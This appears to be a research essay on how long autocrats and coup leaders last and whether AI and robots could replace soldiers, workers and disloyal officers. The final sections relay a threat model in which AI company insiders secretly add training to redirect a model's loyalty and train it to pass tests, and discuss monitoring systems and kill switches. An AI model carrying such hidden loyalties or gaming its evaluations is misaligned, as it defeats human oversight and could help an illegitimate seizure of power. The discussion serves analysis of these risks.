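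How long a regime lasts also depends on its type. In a military regime, as Geddes and colleagues define it, the ruler is an officer whom other officers can restrain. In a personalist regime, one man controls policy and appointments, whether or not he is an officer. The median duration for these two types together was only eight years. Monarchies and regimes run by a dominant party lasted about as long as the unbroken periods of autocracy they were part of. In any given year, a military regime had about a 13% chance of collapsing and a monarchy about 2%.

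The leaders of military regimes were even less secure than the regimes, with a 16% to 20% chance of losing office each year. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, compare coups in such regimes to parliamentary votes of no confidence. Coups removed two of the three leaders of Argentina's military dictatorship of 1966 to 1973, but the regime survived them.

### How long leaders last after a coup

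*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) compares 141 leaders who entered office through coups with 72 who extended their rule through self-coups, using data going back to 1945. The coup leaders lasted 5.4 years on average, compared with 10.8 years for the self-coup leaders. The share of coup leaders still in office dropped steeply at first, and half of them had lost office much sooner after taking power than half of the self-coup leaders had.

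Zhu's explanation is that coup plotters have to dismantle the old government and agree on who will lead. In Chile, for example, the officers who seized power in 1973 planned to rotate the presidency among themselves, but General Augusto Pinochet took control and stayed until 1990. After a self-coup, by contrast, everybody already knows who is in charge, and the ruler can change the government gradually.

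Two of Zhu's counting rules bias the comparison in opposite directions. Zhu counts a self-coup as successful only if the extension lasts at least six months, which leaves out the quickest failures and so raises the average tenure. But the tenure count starts only when the leader's original term would have ended, which shortens the recorded tenures. Xi Jinping, for example, removed China's limit on presidential terms in 2018, but his count begins in 2023.

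Coup leaders' time in power also varies widely around the average. The officers who took power in Niger in 2010 soon handed it back to civilians, as they had promised. Muammar Gaddafi seized Libya in 1969 and ruled for 42 years. Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 and was still president more than 45 years later. Francisco Franco often appears on lists of lasting military rulers, but he won power through a three-year civil war, after the coup he joined in 1936 failed to take control of Spain. He then ruled until his death in 1975.

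Franco's war may have made him safer. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) argue that rivals judge a new dictator by how he took power. Overthrowing an entire regime, through a rebellion, an uprising or a major coup, shows them that many people will take risks for him, while replacing only his boss in a palace coup shows that the ruling group is divided. They estimate that leaders who replaced a whole regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than leaders who came in through a reshuffle or an emergency appointment. The advantage fades after a few years, as allies drift away and the victory grows distant.

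This protection comes from showing that one has loyal supporters, so a usurper who seized an established democracy might not get it, even though they would have to replace the whole regime. Winning with obedient machines would instead show control of force, which might deter rivals just as well for as long as that control looked secure. Winning by hacking the army's communications would show neither loyal support nor control of force.

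### What a yearly risk adds up to

The hazard rate is the chance that a ruler still in office at the start of a year loses power during it. If the rate is the same every year, the average tenure is one divided by the rate. A rate of 12% a year, slightly below the collapse rate for military regimes, gives an average tenure of about eight years.

If rulers had a 12% chance of losing power each year, half would fall in under six years, 28% would remain after ten years and 8% after twenty. A few very long reigns raise the average, so most rulers would fall before reaching it. About one in 200 would match Gaddafi's 42 years.

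By our rough estimate, opponents ousted about 9% of Zhu's coup leaders per year in office (70 of 141 leaders, over about 760 combined years) and a little under 4% of the self-coup leaders (28 leaders, over about 780 years). These rates exclude deaths and voluntary departures, so the total rates of leaving office are higher. After adjusting for income, population and other differences, Zhu finds that coup leaders were 2.4 times as likely as self-coup leaders to be ousted at any given time.

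The yearly risk of losing power usually falls the longer rulers stay in office. This can happen even if no individual ruler becomes safer. Suppose half of all new rulers face a 25% risk every year and the other half face 5%. The average risk begins at 15%. After ten years, nearly all the high-risk rulers have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 7%, although each survivor's own risk is unchanged.

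Rulers can also make themselves safer by removing rivals and promoting loyal people. This is dangerous because the rivals may act before they are removed. Zhu gives the example of Uganda's president Milton Obote, who tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin. Amin won over the army and overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 and lost power to him shortly afterwards.

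What AI would have to do to keep a ruler in power depends on why the early years are dangerous. If they are dangerous because weak rulers fall first, AI would have to make up for support those rulers lacked from the start. If they are dangerous because purges provoke officers, it might be enough for AI to let a ruler dismiss the officers safely. In both cases, AI would save the most rulers soon after the seizure, when rulers fall most often.

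Some dangers grow with time, however. In Sudduth and Bell's results for leaders who replaced a whole regime, doubling the time in office is associated with roughly 30% lower odds of removal by insiders, but about 55% higher odds of removal by outsiders through rebellion, protest or a regime-changing coup. A long-serving leader may have gained control of his own circle while the public's memory of his victory fades.

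### What removes rulers

Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. This figure is often, and rightly, cited as evidence that dictators should fear their friends more than their subjects, but it leaves out dictators who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules. Sudduth and Bell include these exits in their data on 773 non-democratic leaders who took power between 1950 and 2016 and kept it for at least a week. They record an exit for 709 of them.

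| How the leader left | Number | Share of all exits | Share of forced exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, including for health reasons | 386 | 54% | – |
| Natural death | 53 | 7% | – |
| Coup that kept the regime | 83 | 12% | 31% |
| Coup that changed the regime | 66 | 9% | 24% |
| Protest | 31 | 4% | 11% |
| Rebellion | 28 | 4% | 10% |
| Foreign overthrow | 24 | 3% | 9% |
| Assassination | 19 | 3% | 7% |
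| Legal removal by insiders | 19 | 3% | 7% |

Among the 773 leaders Sudduth and Bell studied, coups account for 55% of forced exits but only 21% of all exits. More than half of the leaders left voluntarily, for example when a party chose a successor by its usual procedure. Some of these departures mean little, since Sudduth and Bell class 93 of the leaders as placeholders.

If a ruler's separate risks of losing power are small, adding them gives roughly the total risk. Suppose he has a 7% chance of falling to a coup each year, a 3% chance of falling to a revolt and a 2% chance of dying. His chance of avoiding all three is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 88.4%. Because he can lose power only once, the total risk is about 11.6%, slightly less than the sum of 12%.

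The effect of removing a danger to a ruler is harder to predict than the effect of adding one. A ruler who shuts powerful groups out of his government to prevent a coup may push them towards civil war, a trade-off that Zhu takes from earlier research. Sudduth and Bell raise a related problem. A leader may have a low recorded risk of a coup because he is safe, or because he is likely to resign or die before anyone attempts one. They therefore estimate the chances of all the outcomes together, so that each leader's chances add up to 100% in each year.

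With that warning, the table allows a rough calculation. If AI prevented every forced exit except foreign overthrow, and all the other risks stayed constant, the average autocrat's tenure would rise by only about half, because most autocrats in the table were not forced out. Coup leaders would gain more, because about half of those in Zhu's data were ousted. Ending that risk would at least double their average tenure.

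The other risks would probably not stay constant, though. A president who retires at the end of his term may do so because his party colleagues would remove him if he refused, and he might stay if he no longer needed them. Some departures that look voluntary in the table therefore depend on the same people AI might replace, so the calculation probably understates the effect.

Many dictators have good reason to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders who lost office went into exile, went to prison or were killed by their opponents soon afterwards, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Force ended over 80% of the personalist regimes that fell, while military regimes more often negotiate their exit.

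The sole ruler also faces different enemies from the head of a junta. Geddes (2014) finds that insurgents, popular uprisings and invaders remove military strongmen more often than they remove military regimes or civilian dictators. A coup leader who used machines to free himself from his fellow officers would probably become more like a strongman. He would have less to fear from them, but would still face insurgents, uprisings and invaders.

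### The shift from coups to revolts

Coups were once the most common way for autocrats to lose power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, updated Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10% in the last decade of their data. The share who fell to mass protests, strikes or riots rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, and reached one in four in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab uprisings.

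One likely reason is that fewer juntas were left to have coups. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by 2014. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also point to Western governments that suspended aid after coups, though not always for long. The United States announced after Egypt's 2013 coup that it would suspend military aid, then decided in April 2014 to resume part of it. Social media made protests easier to organise, but it also made protesters easier to track.

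Officers' loyalty still matters to modern autocrats, even if they have less to fear from coups than autocrats did in 1965, because revolts also depend on what armed men decide to do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that peaceful movements have a better chance when they draw soldiers and police away from the ruler, and some scholars think the Egyptian and Tunisian armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown in 2011 because they were professional. An autocrat whose enforcers could not change sides would be safer from many revolts as well as from coups.

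Preventing revolts could also keep a country autocratic for longer than preventing coups would. In the data to 2012, democracy followed 45% of successful revolts but only 10% of successful coups. If a regime used AI to stop protests but generals kept seizing power from one another, the country might remain autocratic for a very long time even though no leader lasted long.

### The coups since 2020

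The data on causes end before a new run of coups. Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries. allAfrica's *Ce que l'on sait des échanges du président de transition du Mali* (2026) reports that one of the resulting military rulers, Mali's General Assimi Goïta, visited two others, in Burkina Faso and Niger, in early November 2026.

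Goïta led Mali's coup in August 2020 and became head of state after another in May 2021. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took over Burkina Faso in September 2022 by removing an officer who had seized power eight months earlier. General Abdourahamane Tiani has ruled Niger since July 2023. By November 2026 the three had been heads of state for about 13 years in total. With a constant hazard of 12% a year, three rulers would all survive that long about one time in five, so we cannot infer from their survival that juntas have become harder to remove. The record of these juntas looks even more ordinary if we count the officer whom Traoré overthrew.

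The most visible threat to Goïta in 2026 came from outside his government. On 25 April, jihadists and separatist rebels attacked the capital and several other cities and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. Goïta took over the defence ministry and appointed a new head of the armed forces. He was still in command on 24 November, when he met his senior officers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* (2026).

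The army had also withdrawn from the northern city of Kidal in April. It returned in October with help from Russia's Africa Corps, according to Associated Press' *Mali Says Its Forces Have Retaken the Northern Rebel Stronghold of Kidal* (2026). The rebels said they had already left. An obedient palace guard would have done little against attacks on that scale. Goïta needed forces that could fight across a large country, and some of them came from abroad.

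A junta's promise to hold elections is a poor guide to when it will leave power. The coup leaders in Guinea and Gabon both won presidential elections in 2025. Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, neither election ended the regime, because an election does that only if someone other than the incumbent or an ally wins and takes office. Zhu noted in 2024 that the officers who seized power in Myanmar in February 2021 had repeatedly extended their state of emergency past the date they had promised.

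### Why the averages may not fit a rich country

All these averages come from countries where coups succeeded. Most of these countries are poor and unstable, and the weakness that let one group of plotters take power often helps the next. This is a selection problem, because the cases we can observe differ systematically from the case we want to predict.

National wealth seems to protect rulers from removal by outsiders. In Sudduth and Bell's results, a doubling of income per person goes with about 22% lower odds of such removal, while the effect on removal by insiders is unclear. The United States is about five doublings richer than Mali, so applying the estimate five times would cut the odds by about 70%. That figure is little better than a guess, because almost none of the leaders in the data had overthrown a rich democracy.

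A usurper in a rich AI power would have more tax revenue and more capable police than Goïta has, but the courts and officials who had opposed the seizure might remove him within weeks. The averages could therefore be too high or too low for him. The Greek colonels who seized power in 1967 lasted seven years and Pinochet lasted almost 17 in Chile, though both overthrew governments with more of a democratic tradition. Neither country was as rich then as the leading AI powers are now.

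AI would also change which plotters succeed. Past coup leaders had to win over at least some officers, who could then help them govern. If someone could use AI to take power with almost no supporters, how long past coup leaders lasted would be a poor guide to how long that person could stay.

Zhu's self-coup leaders may be a better starting point than the average junta for thinking about an established democracy, where a sitting president seems more likely than a colonel to seize power. But many of them, including Xi and Vladimir Putin, ruled countries that were already autocratic, so they too may have had an easier task than an American president would.

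If AI lowered a ruler's yearly risk of losing power by one percentage point, it would add much more time in office for a president who was already fairly safe than for a colonel who was not. Assuming the risk stays constant from year to year, cutting it from 12% to 11% adds less than a year to the average tenure, but cutting it from 4% to 3% adds more than eight years.

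## Whether machines can replace soldiers, police and workers

AI could lower a ruler's yearly risk of losing power by doing work that people might otherwise refuse to do. Soldiers and police are the most urgent case, because a ruler can fall within a day once they stop obeying. Workers put pressure on a ruler more slowly, by withholding the labour and taxes that pay for the police. Most of the evidence so far is about software that watches people rather than machines that coerce them.

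### How refusals spread

When protests began in the Romanian city of Timișoara in December 1989, soldiers obeyed orders and fired on the crowds. The protests continued, the city's factory workers went on strike, and on 20 December the troops pulled back. Two days later the defence minister died in disputed circumstances, and army units in the capital stopped defending the government. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the country for 24 years, fled by helicopter the same day.

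In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, also refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and crowds blocked the first columns that entered the city. But Xu's army went in under other officers. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people. A military court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

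A soldier who refuses alone can expect the same treatment as Xu. If half the regiment refuses, the army can hardly punish everyone, so each refusal makes the next one safer. Sociologists call this a threshold model. Suppose one soldier in a squad of ten will refuse to shoot whatever the others do, another will refuse after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. All ten end up refusing, one after another.

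Suppose a robot replaces the soldier who needed to see one refusal. The first soldier still refuses, but the next needs to see two refusals and sees only one, so he shoots, and so do the rest. If the robot had replaced the most loyal soldier instead, the other nine would still have refused. A few machines could therefore prevent a mutiny or make almost no difference to it, and a ruler would rarely know in advance which soldiers to replace.

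### How much defection matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They recorded a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so a few deserters did not count.

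In Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success, relative to failure, by about 46. The effect is less extreme than it sounds because the multiple applies to the odds, not the probability. If a campaign without defections had a 20% chance of success (odds of one to four), defections would raise it to about 92%. In violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's later book, cites a more modest figure from the book, that defections raise the probability of success by 60%.

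These numbers do not show that defections cause success. Soldiers may change sides because the regime is already collapsing, much as Singh's officers joined whichever side seemed likely to win. Stephan and Chenoweth say they cannot settle this because they did not track the order of events within a campaign. They also could not include campaigns that the police crushed before anyone noticed them, and an obedient automated force might make such failures more common.

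Large-scale defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so many regimes lost without their security forces breaking down. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials may shift their loyalty instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 East Germans marched while thousands of police and soldiers stood ready. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin and decided against using force.

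Robots might have made a large difference in Leipzig if the leadership in Berlin could have commanded them directly, but they would have made none if the same officials had been in command. To remove the risk of refusal, a ruler has to replace the people who pass on orders as well as those who carry them out.

### A force that collapses when 30% refuse

An invented example shows how many enforcers a ruler would have to replace. A security force has 100,000 posts and collapses if 30% of them go unfilled. In this example, machines never refuse, do the job as well as people and need no human help. If machines fill a share *m* of the posts, the force collapses only when the refusal rate among the remaining humans reaches 0.30 / (1 − *m*).

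| Posts filled by machines | Posts filled by people | Refusal rate needed among the people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 30% |
| 20% | 80,000 | 37.5% |
| 40% | 60,000 | 50% |
| 60% | 40,000 | 75% |
| 70% | 30,000 | 100% |
| 80% | 20,000 | No rate is enough |

Once machines fill more than 70% of the posts, the force would still function if every human in it walked out. Each increase in automation also protects the ruler more than the last. Going from no machines to 20% raises the share of humans who must refuse for the force to fail by only 7.5 percentage points, while going from 40% to 60% raises it by 25. A ruler who stopped at 20% would have spent a lot of money for little extra safety, unless the machines happened to interrupt a mutiny, as in the squad of ten.

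The 30% figure is arbitrary, and the real one would depend on the job. Clearing one square for one night might need only a fifth of the force, so up to 80% could refuse. Policing every city for a year might be impossible if 10% refused, and machines would then have to fill more than 90% of the posts before human refusals stopped mattering. No country is close to either level, since robots cannot yet do most of what a soldier or police officer does on the ground.

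The example also gives every post equal importance. In practice, a ruler might automate a palace guard of 5,000 long before the rest of the force. That would protect him from a few hundred mutineers attacking the palace, but he would not be able to hold the country if the other 95,000 enforcers deserted.

### Watching people and coercing them

Software can already do much of the work of finding dissidents, and the best evidence that it reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that police bought more of it in the quarter after local unrest. The places that bought the most AI were therefore often those with the most unrest, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading.

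Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Some conditions, such as thunder on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, help predict whether a place will have unrest too, and the police cannot control them. The researchers checked if weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, though cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that places were calmer because their governments were better run. But police forces chose how much AI to buy, so some other difference between them could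 explain part of the result.

A year after buying facial-recognition AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers and putting more of their recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. This is the study's closest evidence of machines replacing enforcers. The software probably took over some of the surveillance but not the arrests. A department with fewer patrol officers might even find it harder to control a crowd if prevention failed.

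Still, prevention can protect a ruler from mutiny. Arresting twenty organisers at home takes a few willing officers, while clearing a square may take thousands willing to shoot. A ruler who keeps the crowd from forming does not have to find out whether the soldiers will obey. The game-theory model described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) predicts more of this preventive repression as digital technology advances. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, the political scientist Xu Xu found in 2020 that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, so a dictator has less need to buy people's support.

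Less unrest does not necessarily mean a longer-lived regime. Beraja and colleagues did not measure how long regimes last, and they say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright studied regime survival directly in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020). They combined expert ratings of six practices, including internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, and followed dictatorships from 2001 to 2017.

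They found that protests became less likely when a dictatorship used more digital repression. The same governments also relied more on torture and imprisonment, so the new tools seem to have helped the people who carry out repression instead of replacing them. The link between digital repression and longer-lasting regimes was small and statistically insignificant. There could still be a real effect, because dictatorships seldom fall and 17 years is a short period to compare them over. The index mostly covers censorship and shutdowns, and the data end before the recent advances in AI.

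The fall of East Germany suggests that surveillance alone may not keep a government in power. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that the Stasi, its secret police, had one spy for every 66 citizens. AI could provide similar coverage with far fewer people. But the government already knew about the marches in Leipzig, and better information would not have made its officials willing to order an attack.

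AI might also make people less likely to refuse orders while they still do the coercing themselves. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that human oversight becomes meaningless when the people using a system do not comply with it. An officer who arrests everyone on a machine's list without checking the reasons is less likely to notice an order he would refuse. But the six systems the paper compares, including American licence-plate readers and British facial-recognition vans, are all used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so it gives no evidence that machines can take over the use of force.

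### Why strikes work

Unarmed people can bring down a ruler by stopping work. In Poland, strikes in the summer of 1980 forced the Communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law in December 1981, and soldiers and riot police broke the remaining strikes within weeks. Their obedience kept the regime in power for several more years, but it still needed people to work. Soldiers and police could not make the economy recover, and by 1989 the government was negotiating with Solidarity again.

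Economic pressure often comes with defection. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, describes how Filipinos resisted Ferdinand Marcos after he claimed victory in the 1986 election. They boycotted state media and businesses owned by his cronies, and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks. Part of the army then turned against Marcos, and unarmed crowds stood between the rebel soldiers and the loyal ones. Marcos went into exile within weeks of the election, so the effect of the economic pressure alone is hard to judge.

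Automation could weaken this pressure by giving the government revenue that doesn't depend on workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler needs 100 units of revenue a month to pay the enforcers and supply the cities. Taxes on human work bring in 90 and taxes on automated firms bring in 30. If half the workers strike, revenue falls from 120 to 75, and the ruler has to borrow, print money or make concessions. If taxes on automated firms bring in 100 instead, the ruler could cover these costs even if every worker went on strike.

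The ruler would also need the automated firms to produce what the country uses. If dockers went on strike, a ruler with tax revenue from data centres still could not get food unloaded at the port without importing other workers or machines. Hadshar expects manual workers to have this leverage temporarily.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between the owners of capital and everyone else, because a country's output and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. He describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

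Carvalho also mentions that in nineteenth-century Japan, highly trained samurai with swords were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The rifles made ordinary people more valuable to the state, and the samurai lost their position in society. Robot soldiers could make ordinary people less valuable, since a government would need neither a trained elite nor a mass of conscripts to fight for it.

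### The people who keep the machines running

A common reply is that partial automation gives each remaining human more power. The table above left this out by assuming that machines need no help. Suppose instead that the force has 70,000 robots and that 2,000 of its 30,000 human members are technicians who each keep 35 robots working. If 860 technicians stop work, about 30,000 robots will eventually break down, which is enough for the force to collapse. Fewer than 1,000 people can then do what required 30,000 in an entirely human force, provided that they hold out long enough and nobody replaces them.

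A ruler could pay the 2,000 technicians ten times a soldier's wage. That would cost as much as 20,000 soldiers, far less than the 70,000 soldiers whom the robots replaced. The ruler could also watch 2,000 people much more closely than 100,000, and train spare technicians in case some refused. But a small group of specialists may find it easier to agree on a plan, and anyone who can repair a robot can probably sabotage it.

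When a refusal takes effect matters as much as how many people refuse. A soldier's refusal takes effect at once, while robots may keep working for weeks after their technicians leave. Most of the killing in Beijing in June 1989 took place in one night. If robots had done it, a strike by their technicians the next morning would have been too late to prevent the deaths, though it might have stopped the government from occupying the city for the rest of the summer.

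Strikes in other jobs that machines cannot yet do alone would put pressure on the ruler, some sooner than others. A shutdown of the power grid would hurt within hours, although military bases have generators and fuel. A shortage of spare parts might take weeks or months to matter. Installed chips keep working for years, so a ruler with a good stockpile could survive a long embargo.

The people who make the chips would also be much harder to threaten. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. A ruler elsewhere could send robots to force people to work at a power station in his own country, but he could not do the same to engineers in Taiwan or the Netherlands. To stop depending on people entirely, most rulers would need either a complete domestic supply chain or reliable allies abroad.

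AI suppliers could put pressure on a ruler faster than any of these workers could. Carvalho suggests that leading AI companies might become able to launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to essential applications. If a ruler rented the software that ran his police robots, the supplier might be able to disable them overnight. That would limit the ruler's power, but the decision would belong to a company or a foreign government, which might prefer him to the protesters.

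The reply is therefore right that partial automation leaves a ruler dependent on people, but most citizens would not be among them. Ordinary soldiers, clerks and factory workers would lose influence first, while a few technicians, power engineers and foreign suppliers would gain it. A popular uprising would then succeed only if some of those specialists joined it, and the ruler would have good reason to choose them carefully and pay them well. The specialists would lose their influence only when machines could also repair the robots, run the power stations and make the chips.

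## Whether AI solves a ruler's problem of disloyal allies

Soldiers who refuse to shoot can bring a ruler down, but they seldom take his place. His generals, ministers and security chiefs can replace him, and he needs their help to govern. Coups account for 55% of the forced exits in Sudduth and Bell's data. If AI could keep these allies loyal, or let a ruler do without them, it would remove the most common way autocrats lose power by force.

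### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. He can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep it weak and risk defeat by rebels or a foreign state. Machiavelli saw the same problem with mercenary captains, because a capable one would pursue his own greatness and an incompetent one would lose the ruler's wars.

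McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual account omits the enemies a general inherits from the ruler he overthrows. A coup benefits him only if he can defeat them as well.

This example applies their model to invented numbers. A general values being ruler at 100 points and his present job at 50. Staging a coup loses him 10 points, and his army is twice as strong as the ruler's guards, which gives him a two-in-three chance of winning. In peacetime the coup is worth about 57 points, more than the 50 he gets by staying loyal. But if a foreign enemy as strong as his army is about to attack whoever is in power, he has only an even chance of surviving in either job. Loyalty is then worth 25 points and a coup about 23, so he stays loyal.

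In this model, the danger comes from generals who know more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds a large army, and a general who knows that the enemy is weak can safely use that army against him.

An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers therefore have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising.

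### What fear hides from a ruler

A ruler who knew which officers were disloyal could dismiss only those. But people who fear him hide what they think, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about his support. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) gives the example of Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and entered music contests while he was emperor. He could execute his listeners, so he could learn very little about his playing from their applause.

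Praise from officers is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a ruler believes that 80% of his officers are loyal, and that loyal officers always praise him. If only half of the disloyal ones also praise him, an officer's praise should raise the ruler's confidence in that officer's loyalty to 89%. If 95% of them do, it should rise only to 81%, so the praise is almost worthless as evidence.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that repression can still make a ruler safer overall. It hides discontent, but it also makes sending out the security forces easier. A ruler who hears only praise can mobilise forces he may not need, or gamble that the praise is sincere. Ceaușescu lost that gamble when a crowd gathered by party officials in Bucharest jeered at him, and he was dead within four days. In the model, mobilising is so easy for a very repressive ruler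 that he does it every time instead of gambling.

AI might therefore help a ruler without revealing what anyone thinks. If machines could guard every ministry every night at almost no cost, he would not need to know which nights were dangerous. But Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler's forces obey once he mobilises them. If his own commanders are plotting against him, mobilising the guards helps only if someone loyal controls them.

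### Coup-proofing and its price

Rulers who cannot tell who is disloyal try to make coups hard for everyone. In *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the research, Sudduth (2016) uses "coup-proofing" to mean measures that make an army less able to organise a coup. A ruler may split the army into rival forces, create a separate guard, move commanders often or purge officers he distrusts. Saddam Hussein promoted Iraqi officers mainly for political loyalty, restricted joint training and used his intelligence services to watch his own troops.

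The evidence that dividing the armed forces prevents coups is mixed. Sudduth describes a study which found that coups were rarer, and failed more often, where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but that the number of rival forces made no difference. Another study found fewer coup attempts where forces were moderately divided than where they were divided very little or a great deal. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also describes a significant risk that the army will retaliate when a ruler creates a rival force.

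The harm coup-proofing does on the battlefield is clearer. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country had coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought, with attackers losing more soldiers for each defender they killed. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that coup-proofing regimes were substantially less likely to win wars, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

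Passing over good officers may cause much of the damage to an army's ability to fight. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Narang and Talmadge found that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Paramilitary forces and political indoctrination had no significant effect. These are correlations, though, and divided countries may both fear coups more and fight worse for other reasons.

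McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers prefer incompetent officers. They argue that a competent general gets more out of each soldier, so a ruler could appoint him and give him fewer troops. They support this with the careers of Saddam's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War. Scholars disagree about this case, which is one of the best known, and Sudduth notes that Saddam sometimes punished competent officers to stop them from becoming too strong.

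A ruler with a weak army can still stay in power for a long time. Gaddafi ruled for 42 years, even though his army did badly in Chad during that time. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers with weakened armies compensate by forming alliances or seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AI could similarly appeal to rulers who are afraid to strengthen their generals.

### What AI could change

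The easiest step would be to watch insiders more closely. Software could compare senior officers' messages, movements and spending for signs of a plot, without relying on what they say they believe. But plots are rare, so even a good system would flag many innocent people. Suppose five of 1,000 officers are plotting, and the system catches four of them but also flags 5% of the others. The ruler has about 54 suspects, about 50 of them innocent. If he arrests them all, he loses those loyal officers and gives the rest a reason to move against him before they are arrested too.

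The ruler could investigate the 54 further, and AI would make that easier too. Even a poor system might protect him if officers believed it worked, because a plotter has to approach colleagues and most would be afraid to discuss a plot.

AI could also weaken the guardianship dilemma without robots, by giving a ruler his own estimate of the enemy's strength. If he trusted the estimate, he would be less likely to give his generals a larger army than the threat required.

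The ruler could then replace insiders with machines, starting with planning staff, then the commanders who pass on orders, and finally the troops. Each replacement would leave fewer people able to turn a unit against the ruler. But the officers would see this happening and might strike while they still commanded soldiers. Sudduth describes a similar danger when rulers prepare to cut an army's resources, since its officers may overthrow them first to protect what they have. A cautious ruler might introduce the machines as assistants to his generals, or begin with his own guard.

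The largest change would come if a ruler no longer had to choose between competence and loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule, but an AI commander trained only to carry out orders would gain nothing from a coup, however capable it was. The ruler could give it the best weapons, let all his units train together and copy the same system into every command. He would become both safer from coups and stronger in war, which coup-proofing has rarely allowed. Such an army also wouldn't stand aside during an uprising to protect its position under the next government.

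All of this requires that the machine has no aims of its own and that nobody else can change whom it obeys.

### The people behind the machines

Somebody has to train these systems, update them, protect them from hackers and supply the computers. Davidson told AXRP that the people who buy and set up military AI would probably be better placed to redirect its loyalty than the officers who use it.

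Davidson thought the people best placed to tamper with a model inside an AI company would be those who run the final training that shapes its goals. They could add a stage of training without reporting it. Ideally, they would have the staff who test the model in on the plot, but access to the tests might be enough, because they could train the model to pass. Davidson concluded that companies should keep the two teams apart. A ruler could insist on the same separation, but he would still need somebody competent to tell him whether it was working.

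The ruler would still need his engineers after they installed the software. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the ruler's enemies had a similar model, his engineers would have to keep repairing his systems, and anyone who can install a repair might also be able to change whose orders the software follows.

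Good cyber defences can still work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's next models found new flaws in widely used systems but failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. None managed to attack a fully protected target.

A ruler would also want a way to stop machines that malfunctioned. Infobae describes Control Room, a central system OpenAI created to monitor its models' tasks and halt them if necessary. A similar system for a robot army would bring back the guardianship dilemma, because whoever could stop a rogue army could also disarm the ruler. Even if he kept the switch himself, he would have to rely on engineers' word that it worked.

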